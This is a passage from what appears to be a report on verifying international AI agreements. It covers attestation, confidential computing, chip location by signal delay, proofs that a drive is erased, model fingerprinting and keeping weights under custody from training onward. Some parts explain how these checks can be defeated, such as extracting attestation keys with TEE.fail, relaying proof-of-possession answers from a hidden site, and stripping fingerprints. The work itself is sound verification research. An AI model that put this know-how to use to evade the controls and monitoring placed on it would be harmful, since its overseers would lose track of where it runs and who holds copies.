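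The FDA's review (2016) noted that the labels suggested the vials were made between 1946 and 1964. The building dated only from 1968, so the vials must have come from elsewhere. The scientist had used the cold room since 1992 and recalled that it wasn't empty when he arrived. The FDA had taken over the laboratories in 1972, but it made no complete inventory in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated, or in 2003, when new American rules on dangerous pathogens began. No one person was responsible for the room. A CDC spokesman said "we don't know why this stuff showed up" (East Idaho News, *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found in Unapproved Maryland Lab*, 2014).

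The records were good once the vials were in a secure laboratory. Access logs showed that nobody entered the room from the evening of 1 July until investigators arrived on 7 July. The CDC destroyed the six variola vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. But nobody knows how many vials the boxes originally held, so it is impossible to tell whether any were removed in the previous half-century.

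The FDA hadn't lied about its stock, because it didn't know it had one. In the same way, a forgotten checkpoint or backup could make an AI developer's declaration about sites A and B false without anyone intending to cheat. The FDA has since done a full inventory and made one person responsible for each storage unit that holds dangerous agents. A developer could do something similar for its drives, which would help make its declaration accurate but wouldn't convince a rival that it was honest.

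Even if every vial of variola, the smallpox virus, were destroyed, someone might be able to make the virus again. Scientists published its genome in the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Both official laboratories still hold variola, although WHO recommended in 1996 that they destroy it by the end of June 1999.

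### How much can silence prove?

Undeclared chemical weapons were found in Libya seven years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in Syria more than 12 years after it joined. The smallpox vials were found 34 years after eradication. The shells in Libya, the bombs in Syria and the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe were all revealed when governments changed, and a scientist found the smallpox because he was moving out. None of them were found by checking a declared item against its description.

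A verifier may still reason that if there were a hidden stock, somebody would probably have found it by now. How far this should reassure her depends on the annual chance $h$ that a hidden stock would come to light. If that chance stays the same, then after $t$ years in which nothing turns up,

$\text{odds of a hidden stock} = \text{initial odds} \times (1-h)^t$.

Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion. If $h$ is 5%, ten quiet years lower it to about 13%, and 34 quiet years to about 4%. If $h$ is 1%, ten quiet years lower it only to about 18%. Missiles and chemical weapons need storage sites, guards and maintenance crews, all of which raise $h$. A drive that one person keeps in a drawer has a much lower $h$, at least until someone uses the model on it.

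None of these regimes could prove that nothing remained, so governments have also prepared in case something did. Several keep smallpox vaccine, and armies still train with gas masks. Governments that can't rule out a hidden copy of a model could similarly test the declared copies and build defences against what they find.

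## Attestation in computing, trade and finance

American inspectors had to watch the gate at Votkinsk to see which missiles left the plant. Computer engineers, diamond traders and crypto exchanges have too many items to check in person, so they rely on attestations, which are signed statements that a device or an institution observed or did something. An attestation covers the object the signer examined, the property checked and the time of the check. It is evidence of the object's later condition only if someone controls what happens to the object in between.

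| Scheme | Who signs | What the signature covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A chip, with a built-in key | The software a computer loaded | At start-up |
| Software provenance | The system that builds the software | The source and steps behind a file with a given hash | At the end of the build |
| Kimberley Process | The exporting country's authority | A sealed parcel of rough diamonds | At export |
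| Proof of reserves | An exchange, with the keys to its coins | Coins under the exchange's control | At one chosen moment |

### A signature from a chip

Suppose the developer of the example model claims that the computers at site A run only software that the verifier has approved. Remote attestation is a way to check this from a distance. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. One of their examples is a bank whose systems reject any computer that can't show it is in good order.

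Altered software could produce a false report about itself, so the computer hashes each program before starting it. Code in permanent memory hashes the first program, that program hashes the next, and so on up to the operating system. A protected part of the machine then signs the list of hashes with a secret key, which the manufacturer certifies. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

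A cheat could save an old signed list and send it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable random number, called a challenge, and the chip signs it together with the list. The verifier then knows the chip signed after she sent the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues call this only a "rough" date, because the hashes may be much older than the signature. If a computer started up on 1 June and the verifier sends her challenge on 30 June, she gets a fresh signature on a description of what the computer loaded 29 days earlier. The software could also change immediately after the chip signs. Birkholz and colleagues think designers can only narrow this gap to something the verifier is willing to accept.

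Engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Malicious software can exploit it by installing itself after one check and deleting itself before the next. If the verifier checks on the hour, it misses a program that is present only from 9:05 to 9:55.

*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes a remedy for small devices such as sensors. Hardware in the device detects every change to its program and stores the time of the latest one in protected memory. The verifier compares that time with the time of the last authorised update. If the stored time is later, someone changed the program, even if they have since changed it back. Checking the stored time is also much quicker than hashing the whole program. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) proves mathematically that an attacker who changed the program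 could pass the check only by forging the stored time, which has a negligible chance of success.

The same hardware could show that nobody had altered a file of weights, but it couldn't show whether anyone had copied the file, because copying doesn't change it. Recording the time of the last read wouldn't help much either, because a computer running the model reads the weights constantly.

### Confidential computing

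Confidential computing is meant to prevent unauthorised reading, which would be more useful than recording it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works on a recent generation of AI chips. The user's software runs in an isolated part of the computer, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the computer's own operating system never has. NVIDIA extends this isolation to its AI chips and encrypts the connections between them. An AI chip releases the keys for a session only after it has passed attestation. The weights, the users' prompts and the model's replies then stay protected while they are in use.

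*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how each NVIDIA chip has its own secret built into the hardware. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make the key that signs its reports, so altered firmware should result in a different key. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. The report identifies the chip's firmware and driver. For the attestation to also cover a particular weights file, the approved software would have to hash the file as it loads and include the hash.

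A Chinese government using this system would rely on an American company for the secret, the certificates and the list of revoked certificates. Baker and colleagues propose research on how to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design. They also propose research on how trusted system software could work out what code a chip is running, and where the model and data are, when the operator is trying to disguise them. Workload certificates for training would need progress on both projects.

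In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use the recordings to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems, including attestation keys that would let the attacker run AI work without NVIDIA's protections while appearing to have them. Anyone with an attestation key can sign a false report, and a remote verifier will find the signature valid.

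Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that physical attacks of this kind are outside what the companies' products are designed to resist. AMD doesn't plan to provide a fix. This position may be reasonable for customers who mostly worry about hackers on the network. But under an AI agreement, the party being checked keeps the machines in its own building, so in addition to attestation the verifier would need seals and cameras around the servers, much as the IAEA has around containers of plutonium.

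Attestation can also be a condition for access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to devices that pass attestation. The company then controls which devices can use the model, at least for copies that nobody has decrypted yet.

### Signed software builds

In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into its product while the company was building it. SolarWinds had signed the altered updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The signatures were genuine, but they showed only that the files came from SolarWinds, not that the files matched the source code its programmers had written.

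Software provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. It typically names the source code, the system that built the program from it, and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for such records. Its *Build* guidelines start at level 0, which requires nothing. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, which helps to catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record so that users can detect tampering that happens after the build. Level 3 requires a build service hardened against tampering during the build, the kind that happened at SolarWinds. A level 3 build service can still build a program from malicious source code, and version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate set of levels for the source.

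A related system, in-toto, covers a series of steps. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If a tester approves one file and the packager starts from another, the hashes don't match, and the verifier can see that the file changed between those two steps.

A training cluster could sign a record of how a model's weights were produced in the same way. This would be far cheaper than re-running parts of the training, but the developer or its supplier would operate the signing system. A customer might accept that, but a rival government would want to control the signing system or repeat some of the training.

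A file's provenance shows how it was made but not where copies of it are. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, announced a serious security flaw. Users soon knew exactly which versions had the flaw, but many didn't know which of their computers had those versions, and some organisations spent weeks searching. Those organisations were searching their own machines and wanted to find the copies, whereas a verifier looking for hidden weights has to search machines owned by someone who doesn't want them found.

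A computer's owner can also set it to run only files with acceptable provenance. This is useful against malicious updates because the owner wants the protection, but the owner of an unauthorised copy at site C would leave the check off.

### Certificates for diamonds

Governments set up the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel groups from paying for wars with rough (uncut) diamonds. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026). The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) requires every international shipment of rough diamonds to travel in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate from the exporting country. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and the importing authority must confirm what it has received.

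A US rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Kimberley Process Certificate* specifies that the certificate includes a statement that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with" the scheme, and the country of origin if all the stones in a parcel come from the same country.

The seal connects the certificate to the stones only between export and import. Before export, officials depend on licences, traders' records and the exporter's declaration to know where the stones came from. After import, dealers open the parcels, sort the stones and mix them with others. Rough diamonds have no serial numbers, so nobody can reliably match a loose stone to its old certificate.

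A 2006 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, quoted in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, found that the United States had no effective system for confirming that imports had arrived. Without confirmation, a parcel could go missing on the way and the exporting country might never find out. The Kimberley Process has also warned traders about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

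*A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024) describes rough diamonds that Belgian authorities seized in Antwerp. The diamonds had arrived through Dubai with a certificate giving the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin, but investigators believed that associates of Badica, a Central African trading company, had bought them in areas of the Central African Republic held by the Séléka rebels and smuggled them out. The UN sanctioned Badica and its Belgian sister company in August 2015. A former member of the UN's panel of experts told Beevor that other companies also bought from rebels and that Badica still considered the sanctions unfair.

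The Kimberley Process suspended diamond exports from the Central African Republic in 2013 but later allowed them from parts of the south-west. From 2019, its monitors inspected photographs of these diamond parcels after the stones had left the country, looking for the mix of sizes, colours and clarity typical of the permitted areas. According to an expert who had worked on the monitoring team, the pictures were often too poor to judge and arrived months late, and smugglers may have learned to imitate the expected mix. By the time the monitors saw a suspicious parcel, dealers had dispersed the stones.

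Many smugglers could take the stones across the border instead of deceiving the monitors. The campaign group Partnership Africa Canada found that poor controls and corruption in Cameroon were letting Central African stones into the legal trade, according to *Cameroon involved in Central African ‘conflict diamonds’ trade*. Official exports from the Central African Republic fell from 365,917 carats in 2012 to 118,044 in 2022. Beevor cites estimates that smugglers took out diamonds worth between $183 million and $240 million from 2016 to 2020. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* concludes that the embargo encouraged smuggling and often hurt miners more than armed groups. The Kimberley Process lifted the last restrictions in November 2024.

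The Kimberley Process has had some success. Beevor notes that diamond industry sources, among others, credit it with reducing conflict diamonds from 4% to 1% of formal sales. Participants must also publish production and trade figures. Each carat can leave the mine only once, so a country that exports more than it mines and imports would need to explain the difference. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of the Congo, whose exports far exceeded its known production.

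Participants also disagree about what the certificate should certify. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2003 François Bozizé, whose rebel forces had exploited diamonds, seized power in the Central African Republic. Once he was president, the diamonds his troops had exploited no longer met the definition. According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, the definition still excluded violence by government forces when a meeting opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, and the diamond industry's representative was urging governments that week to agree on a broader one. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise disagree about what a valid certificate that a model is "safe" means.

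### Coins that can't be in two places

Customers of a crypto exchange usually leave their coins with it and see only an account balance. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. Several competitors then published proofs of reserves to show that they still had their customers' coins.

A proof of reserves for bitcoin uses the currency's public ledger, a record of every transaction. Thousands of computers keep matching copies of it. The ledger assigns coins to addresses, and spending coins from an ordinary address requires its secret key. An exchange lists its addresses and signs a message with each address's key. Anyone can then look up the balances at a chosen moment and add them up. If the total is 100,000 bitcoin, the exchange had access to at least that much at that moment.

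An exchange may owe its customers more than it holds, so some exchanges also publish a single hash computed from all their customers' balances. To make it, the exchange hashes each balance together with an identifier, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. A customer can check that the total includes her balance using a few of the intermediate hashes, about 20 if there are a million customers. If the exchange leaves someone out, only that person can notice. When 1% of customers check and the exchange omits 300 at random, there is about a 5% chance that nobody notices. A dishonest exchange would omit accounts that have been inactive for years, which makes it much more likely to go unnoticed.

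Even a complete list of customers omits what the exchange owes to banks and other lenders. In March 2023 the US regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits. The reports also cover only the chosen moment, so an exchange 20,000 bitcoin short could borrow that amount for the day and return it the next.

Two exchanges could each claim the same 20,000 bitcoin by passing the coins back and forth, provided they published their proofs on different days. This would fail if both had to prove their holdings at the same moment, because the ledger assigns each coin to only one address at a time. Once the network has accepted a payment, it rejects any attempt to spend the same coins again. Evidence that the coins are at one address is therefore also evidence that they aren't anywhere else. The clause about sites A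 and B requires this kind of evidence because it includes the word "only", and a matching hash can't provide it.

The secret key to an address, like a file of weights, can be copied. If an employee copied it, the exchange could still sign every message correctly, so a proof of reserves shows that the exchange can spend the coins but not that nobody else can. If the employee spent the coins, the payment would appear on the ledger, where everyone could see it. Running a stolen copy of the example model, however, leaves no entry on any shared record.

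The parties could set up a ledger for weights that lists each permitted copy and records every transfer. This would help keep declarations consistent, but an unlisted copy of a model would work just as well as a listed one. A bitcoin, by contrast, has value because other people accept what the ledger records about it.

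## What can be proved about a single copy

With a list of permitted copies, the verifier would at least know which copies the developer admits to having. She can test those copies, and the machines that hold them, quite thoroughly. She can check remotely that the developer still has a file, roughly where a chip is, and whether a drive is empty. If she finds an unlisted model, she may be able to tell whether it derives from a listed one.

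### Checking that a file still exists

Suppose the developer says that its copy of the example model is intact. If the verifier asked for the hash of the whole file, the developer could repeat the published hash even if it had deleted the weights. The verifier therefore needs to ask a question whose answer the developer can't have saved.

In a proof of possession, the verifier treats the file as a series of blocks, for instance a million blocks of 1 MB each. She picks some blocks at random and sends the developer their numbers and a fresh random key. The developer returns a hash of the key and those blocks, which nobody can compute without having the blocks.

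The verifier has to know the right answer without having the weights. Customers of online storage have a similar problem when they want to check that the company still has their files without keeping copies themselves. One solution is to prepare the questions in advance. While the trusted cluster has the weights loaded, it could choose 1,000 sets of blocks and keys, work out the answers, and give the questions and answers to the verifier. She could then ask one question a day for almost three years without seeing the weights.

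Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, calculate the chance of detecting missing blocks with the same formula that applies to finding false segments in a training transcript. If 1% of the file is missing, requesting 300 blocks therefore gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss. For 512 blocks, the paper reports 99.94%, but the formula gives about 99.4%.

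A correct answer shows that the developer can reach a copy. It doesn't show that the copy is at site A, because a computer there could forward the question to site C and pass the answer back. It also doesn't show whether other copies exist, since the developer needs only one to answer.

### Measuring how far away a chip is

Signal delay can narrow down where an answer comes from. To locate a chip, the verifier sets up a computer at a known place, called a landmark server. The server sends a challenge for the chip to sign with its secret key, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the round trip takes 2 ms, the chip's distance from the server is at most

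$\dfrac{300 \times 2}{2} = 300$ km.

The chip is probably much closer than that. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 1 ms of the 2 ms, a chip at the end of a straight cable would be about 100 km away. But the verifier can't rely on this lower figure, because a cheat might use a faster connection or sign more quickly than she expects.

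An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. The method is therefore good at showing that a chip is near a server, but poor at showing that it is outside a particular country when no server is near. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 ms can't be in China. If it takes 20 ms, it could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The verifier can narrow down the chip's location by measuring the delay to several servers in different places.

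All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warns that current chip security wouldn't stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The attacker could then put the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark server and send the chip anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physical inspections instead, in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave.

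The method locates the key, but no copy of the weights contains anything unique to it that could serve as a key. The verifier could time a proof of possession in the same way, asking for one block at a time. An answer within 2 ms would show that a copy is within 300 km of the server. But if sites A and C both had copies, the nearby one could answer every request while the other stayed switched off. Locating the chips at site A doesn't rule out a second copy either, because they can send the weights to site C while their keys stay where they are.

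### Tracking chips in 2026

Governments are interested in checking chip location by signal delay mainly because of smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling Nvidia H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, says the method would need only new software and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using delay as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong.

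The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to do it, including audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and signals to a landmark server. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of these would be enough, and that the Commerce Department would choose which. He also complains that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 asks only for "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can arrange for the chips to be there.

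The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that a compulsory tracking feature would give hackers a new way to attack the chips.

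On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software estimates chips' locations partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also uses attestation to confirm that chips from Nvidia's two latest generations are genuine. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, twice as many as the example run needs but a small share of those Nvidia has sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds") noted that Nvidia had given neither a timetable nor an exact method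 for checking locations during audits. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for customers who don't comply.

The Chip Security Act was still pending on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI regulation who gave at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress up to a 65% chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Even then, the government could only locate smuggled chips, not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track"). Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year requiring each advanced chip to check that it has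 a valid licence before operating.

TecnoAndroid also points out that you can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it, since a company can rent chips in another country over the internet. A chip that never leaves Malaysia could therefore run a model for a customer in China.

### Proving that a drive is empty

Suppose the developer wants to retire a 2 TB drive at site A that holds the example model, and the verifier wants to be sure the weights are no longer on it. Searching the drive wouldn't settle this, because the developer could have encrypted or disguised the weights. Perito and Tsudik proposed a method for small devices, such as wireless sensors, that makes searching unnecessary. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device stores the data, overwriting everything else, and sends it back.

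Random data can't be compressed, so filling the device's memory with it leaves no room for anything else. If the device keeps $b$ bits of old data, it is missing $b$ bits of the new data and has to guess them, with a $2^{-b}$ chance of getting them all right. If it keeps even 100 bits (about 12 letters of text), that chance is less than one in $10^{30}$.

Sending everything back is slow, so the device can return a short hash instead. Perito and Tsudik use a hash that requires a key, and the key is the last few bits the verifier sends, so the device has to store everything else before it can start computing. The device could compute an ordinary hash as the data arrived, without storing the data. In their test on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about a minute and computing the fastest of the keyed hashes they tested took 28 seconds.

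Sending the random data for the 2 TB drive would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. A cheap hard drive writes perhaps 200 MB a second, so filling it would take nearly three hours, and reading it back would take just as long. The verifier can skip most of the reading by checking random blocks. If the drive still held the whole terabyte of weights, half the random data would be missing, and the drive would have about a one in a million chance of passing 20 block checks. If the developer had compressed the weights to 500 GB, a quarter would be missing, and the verifier would need 48 checks for the same assurance.

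The calculation assumes that the drive holds only 2 TB. Someone could cheat by relabeling a 4 TB drive and changing its firmware to report half the space. Solid-state drives also have spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach, often about 7% of the total. On this drive that would be 140 GB, too little for the example model but enough for the student model with 100 billion weights from the distillation example. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has altered the hardware, and they note that no software check can be reliable if somebody has.

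Their method also requires that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could keep the weights, store the random data on a second drive and fetch each block when the verifier asked for it. Inspectors can prevent this by jamming the device's signals or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced this condition with a time limit. The verifier asks for one random block after another and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. They proved that this works if any outside helper is far enough away. The time limit wouldn't work well in a data centre, because a solid-state drive takes around a tenth of a millisecond to find a block, and in that time a signal could travel 15 km and back. An inspector would do better to unplug the drive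 and connect it to her own computer.

Researchers have tested these methods only on very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven of them on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 KB of memory. All seven were feasible, though slower devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. Some would be useless for a large drive. One needs very little communication, but its running time grows with the square of the memory, and a 2 TB drive has about 4.5 million times as much memory as the largest device tested. Another guarantees only that 1/32 of the memory has been overwritten, which would leave more than 1.9 TB of the 2 TB drive for the weights.

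Filling a drive also doesn't guarantee that nobody can recover the old data. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their method from tools for destroying data, which have to prevent a laboratory from recovering the data from physical traces. The inspector would probably rather watch someone shred a $90 drive than rely on a proof of erasure, which makes more sense for storage systems that are expensive to replace.

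### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

If the drive passes, the verifier knows the weights aren't on it, but the developer may have copied them to another drive beforehand.

No protocol can verify that a developer has erased ordinary data from every drive it owns, including hidden ones. Suppose a developer copies the weights to a spare drive, locks the spare in a safe, and then erases the original. Whatever the verifier asks, the developer can ignore the safe and respond exactly as an honest one would, so it is just as likely to pass. The two-worlds argument about training records therefore still holds when the verifier can ask any questions, in any order, for as long as she likes.

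Proofs of possession work because a developer without the weights can't answer questions that require them. No similar test can show that a developer doesn't have the weights, because one that has them can always behave as if it didn't. A verifier can settle whether another copy exists only by finding the drive that holds it or by having controlled the weights since before anyone could copy them.

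### Deletion with quantum data

Quantum physics does allow a proof of deletion, but only for information encoded in a quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare it to locking a message in a safe and lending the safe to someone without the key. If the borrower returns the safe unopened, he can never read the message, even if he gets the key later. This doesn't work with an ordinary encrypted file, because he can return the file and keep a copy, whereas nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.

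Their scheme uses qubits, quantum objects that each give one bit when measured. It uses two ways to prepare and measure a qubit, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring a qubit in the basis the sender used gives the bit she put in, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

The sender encodes random bits in a series of qubits, choosing the computational or Hadamard basis at random for each, and sends them without revealing her choices. She uses the bits in the computational basis to scramble the message and those in the Hadamard basis to check the deletion. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, an ordinary string of bits. This destroys the bits he would need to unscramble the message. The sender then checks that the results match her bits wherever she used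 the Hadamard basis.

The recipient can't cheat by measuring only the check qubits properly, because he doesn't know which ones they are. If he measured all the qubits in the computational basis to save the message, each check bit in his reply would have a 50% chance of being right. With 100 check qubits, he would get them all right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The real scheme tolerates some errors, because quantum devices are noisy. The sender must not reveal the key until she has his reply. If he had the key while he still held the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing them and then produce a valid proof of deletion.

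Broadbent and Islam say current technology is good enough for their scheme, since honest users only have to prepare and measure single qubits. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. One version needs only ordinary, non-quantum communication between the two parties.

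None of this helps with the example model. Its weights were ordinary numbers on 50,000 chips from the first day of training, and anyone who copied them then has no qubits to return. To run a model sent in quantum form, a recipient would also have to decrypt it into ordinary numbers, which they could copy. The proof covers only a message that the recipient has never read. A developer might use it for a sealed backup, which another party would store and later prove they had never opened, but the weights alone would take more than eight trillion qubits. The developer could instead encrypt the weights in the usual way and put only a short decryption key in quantum form. The other party could then keep a copy of the encrypted file, and anyone with that copy who later broke the encryption could read the weights.

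### Recognising a copy

If an inspector finds an unlisted model at site C, its hash will identify it only if nobody has altered the file. Companies worried about model theft have the same problem, and researchers have developed better tests for it. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) describes fingerprinting, in which the owner adds a hidden mark to a model and releases only the marked version. If an examiner can read the suspect model's weights, she can also compare them directly with the original's.

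A direct comparison can be very convincing because models have so many weights. Two unrelated lists of a trillion random numbers have a correlation within a few millionths of zero, while a lightly fine-tuned copy has a correlation close to 1 with the original. Real models aren't lists of random numbers, so some correlation may occur by chance, and a thief can reorder a model's internal units to hide the resemblance. An examiner may be able to undo the reordering by matching units that respond the same way to the same inputs.

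Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, developed a test for image generators that doesn't require adding a mark. It relies on models doing slightly better on data they were trained on, an effect that also helps verifiers check training transcripts. The owner keeps part of the training data secret, for example 5,000 of 50,000 images. The examiner adds noise to each secret image, has the suspect model reconstruct it, and measures the error. She then counts the images whose error is lower than would be usual for images the model had never seen.

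Suppose she sets the threshold so that 1% of unseen images pass. For a model with no connection to the original, about 50 of the 5,000 images should pass, and the chance of 90 or more passing is less than one in a million. Jiang and colleagues require a result at least that unlikely to occur by chance, and they also require the suspect model to do clearly better on the secret images than several unrelated models. They report that the test still works after a thief fine-tunes the model or slightly changes its weights, and that it holds up better than watermarks.

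The examiner needs full access to both models, which the trusted cluster could provide. Choosing the secret data is harder under an arms agreement. If the developer hid the copy at site C, it has an incentive to supply images that the model never saw. The cluster could instead draw images at random from the training data the developer committed to before the run. Other developers must not have used those images, or a model that isn't a copy might fail the test.

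Jiang and colleagues tested only image generators, so it is unclear how well a similar test would work on a language model with a trillion weights. They also exclude models trained from scratch and treat distillation as a borderline case. A student model that learned only from a teacher's answers may have no recognisable trace of the teacher's training data.

If the model at site C passes the test, the verifier has strong evidence that the developer's declaration is false. She learns much less from testing many other models without finding a match. After 10,000 negative results, she knows that those 10,000 models aren't recognisable derivatives, but there could still be a copy she had no chance to test, such as one on a drive in a safe.

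Fingerprints could also help her find out where a copy came from. If the developer put slightly different marks in the copies at sites A and B, the marks in a stolen copy would show which site leaked it. The two files would have different hashes, so the developer would have to declare both. A thief with access to both sites could compare the files and remove the marks where the files differed.

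## Keeping weights under custody from the start of training

To rule out hidden copies, the verifier has to control the weights from the start. When training begins, the example model is a set of random numbers inside one building. If nothing containing the weights leaves the building on the first day, every copy is still inside at the end of that day. The same reasoning applies to each later day, so if nothing containing the weights has left by day 300, the verifier can conclude that there are no copies elsewhere without having searched for them.

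Custody means controlling every copy of the weights, from the first checkpoint on, in a way that a verifier can check. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to custody because the record covers the building's exits as well as the training. In World 2 the engineer has to take his drive past a guarded door, so the record differs from the one in World 1. The verifier still depends on a negative claim, that the building has no exit she doesn't know about, but she can inspect the building for one.

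Custody has to begin early because a thief can finish training a model that someone else started. The example run does about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day. Someone who copied the checkpoint from day 33 could complete the remaining 57 days of training with just under $10^{26}$ operations, which would not break the sample clause on training.

### The building

Harack and colleagues think inspectors already have the tools to confirm what equipment a data centre contains and how it is connected. Inspectors would work there intensively before training starts and return when the operator replaces hardware, when the verifier challenges something, or at random. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would monitor for tampering without revealing what the chips compute. Guards at the doors would have a harder job than the inspectors at Votkinsk, because a terabyte of weights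 fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

The building has to control data as well as people, so it also needs what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter. They describe three basic designs. In the first, the building is air-gapped, with no connection to the outside, so couriers bring in encrypted drives and deliver the decryption keys separately. This is difficult because the designers have to rule out every possible signal, including radio and sound, and it is unclear how a verifier could reliably check that they have. In the second, devices that both sides trust keep hashes of all data that crosses the boundary, so that the prover can later show what the data was. In the third, a gateway encrypts all outgoing data with one key from each side, so that neither can read it alone. The second and third designs can be used together. Harack and colleagues warn that a verifier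 who sees all the traffic still won't know its full meaning, so they wouldn't rely on a perimeter alone.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of draft rules for protecting models from the most capable governments, has a similar design. Every system that needs direct access to the weights sits in a "weight enclave" inside a single facility and runs only authorised software. A developer can have several enclaves but can't link them by network. Sites A and B would therefore be separate enclaves, and the finished weights would travel from one to the other on an encrypted drive under guard.

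Keeping weights under custody from the start of training conflicts with training one model at several sites. If two sites each sent the other a terabyte of updates every hour, 24 TB would leave each building every day in normal operation, and the verifier would have to make sure that none of it went anywhere else. The *SL5 Standard* treats this as a key open question.

### From files to keys

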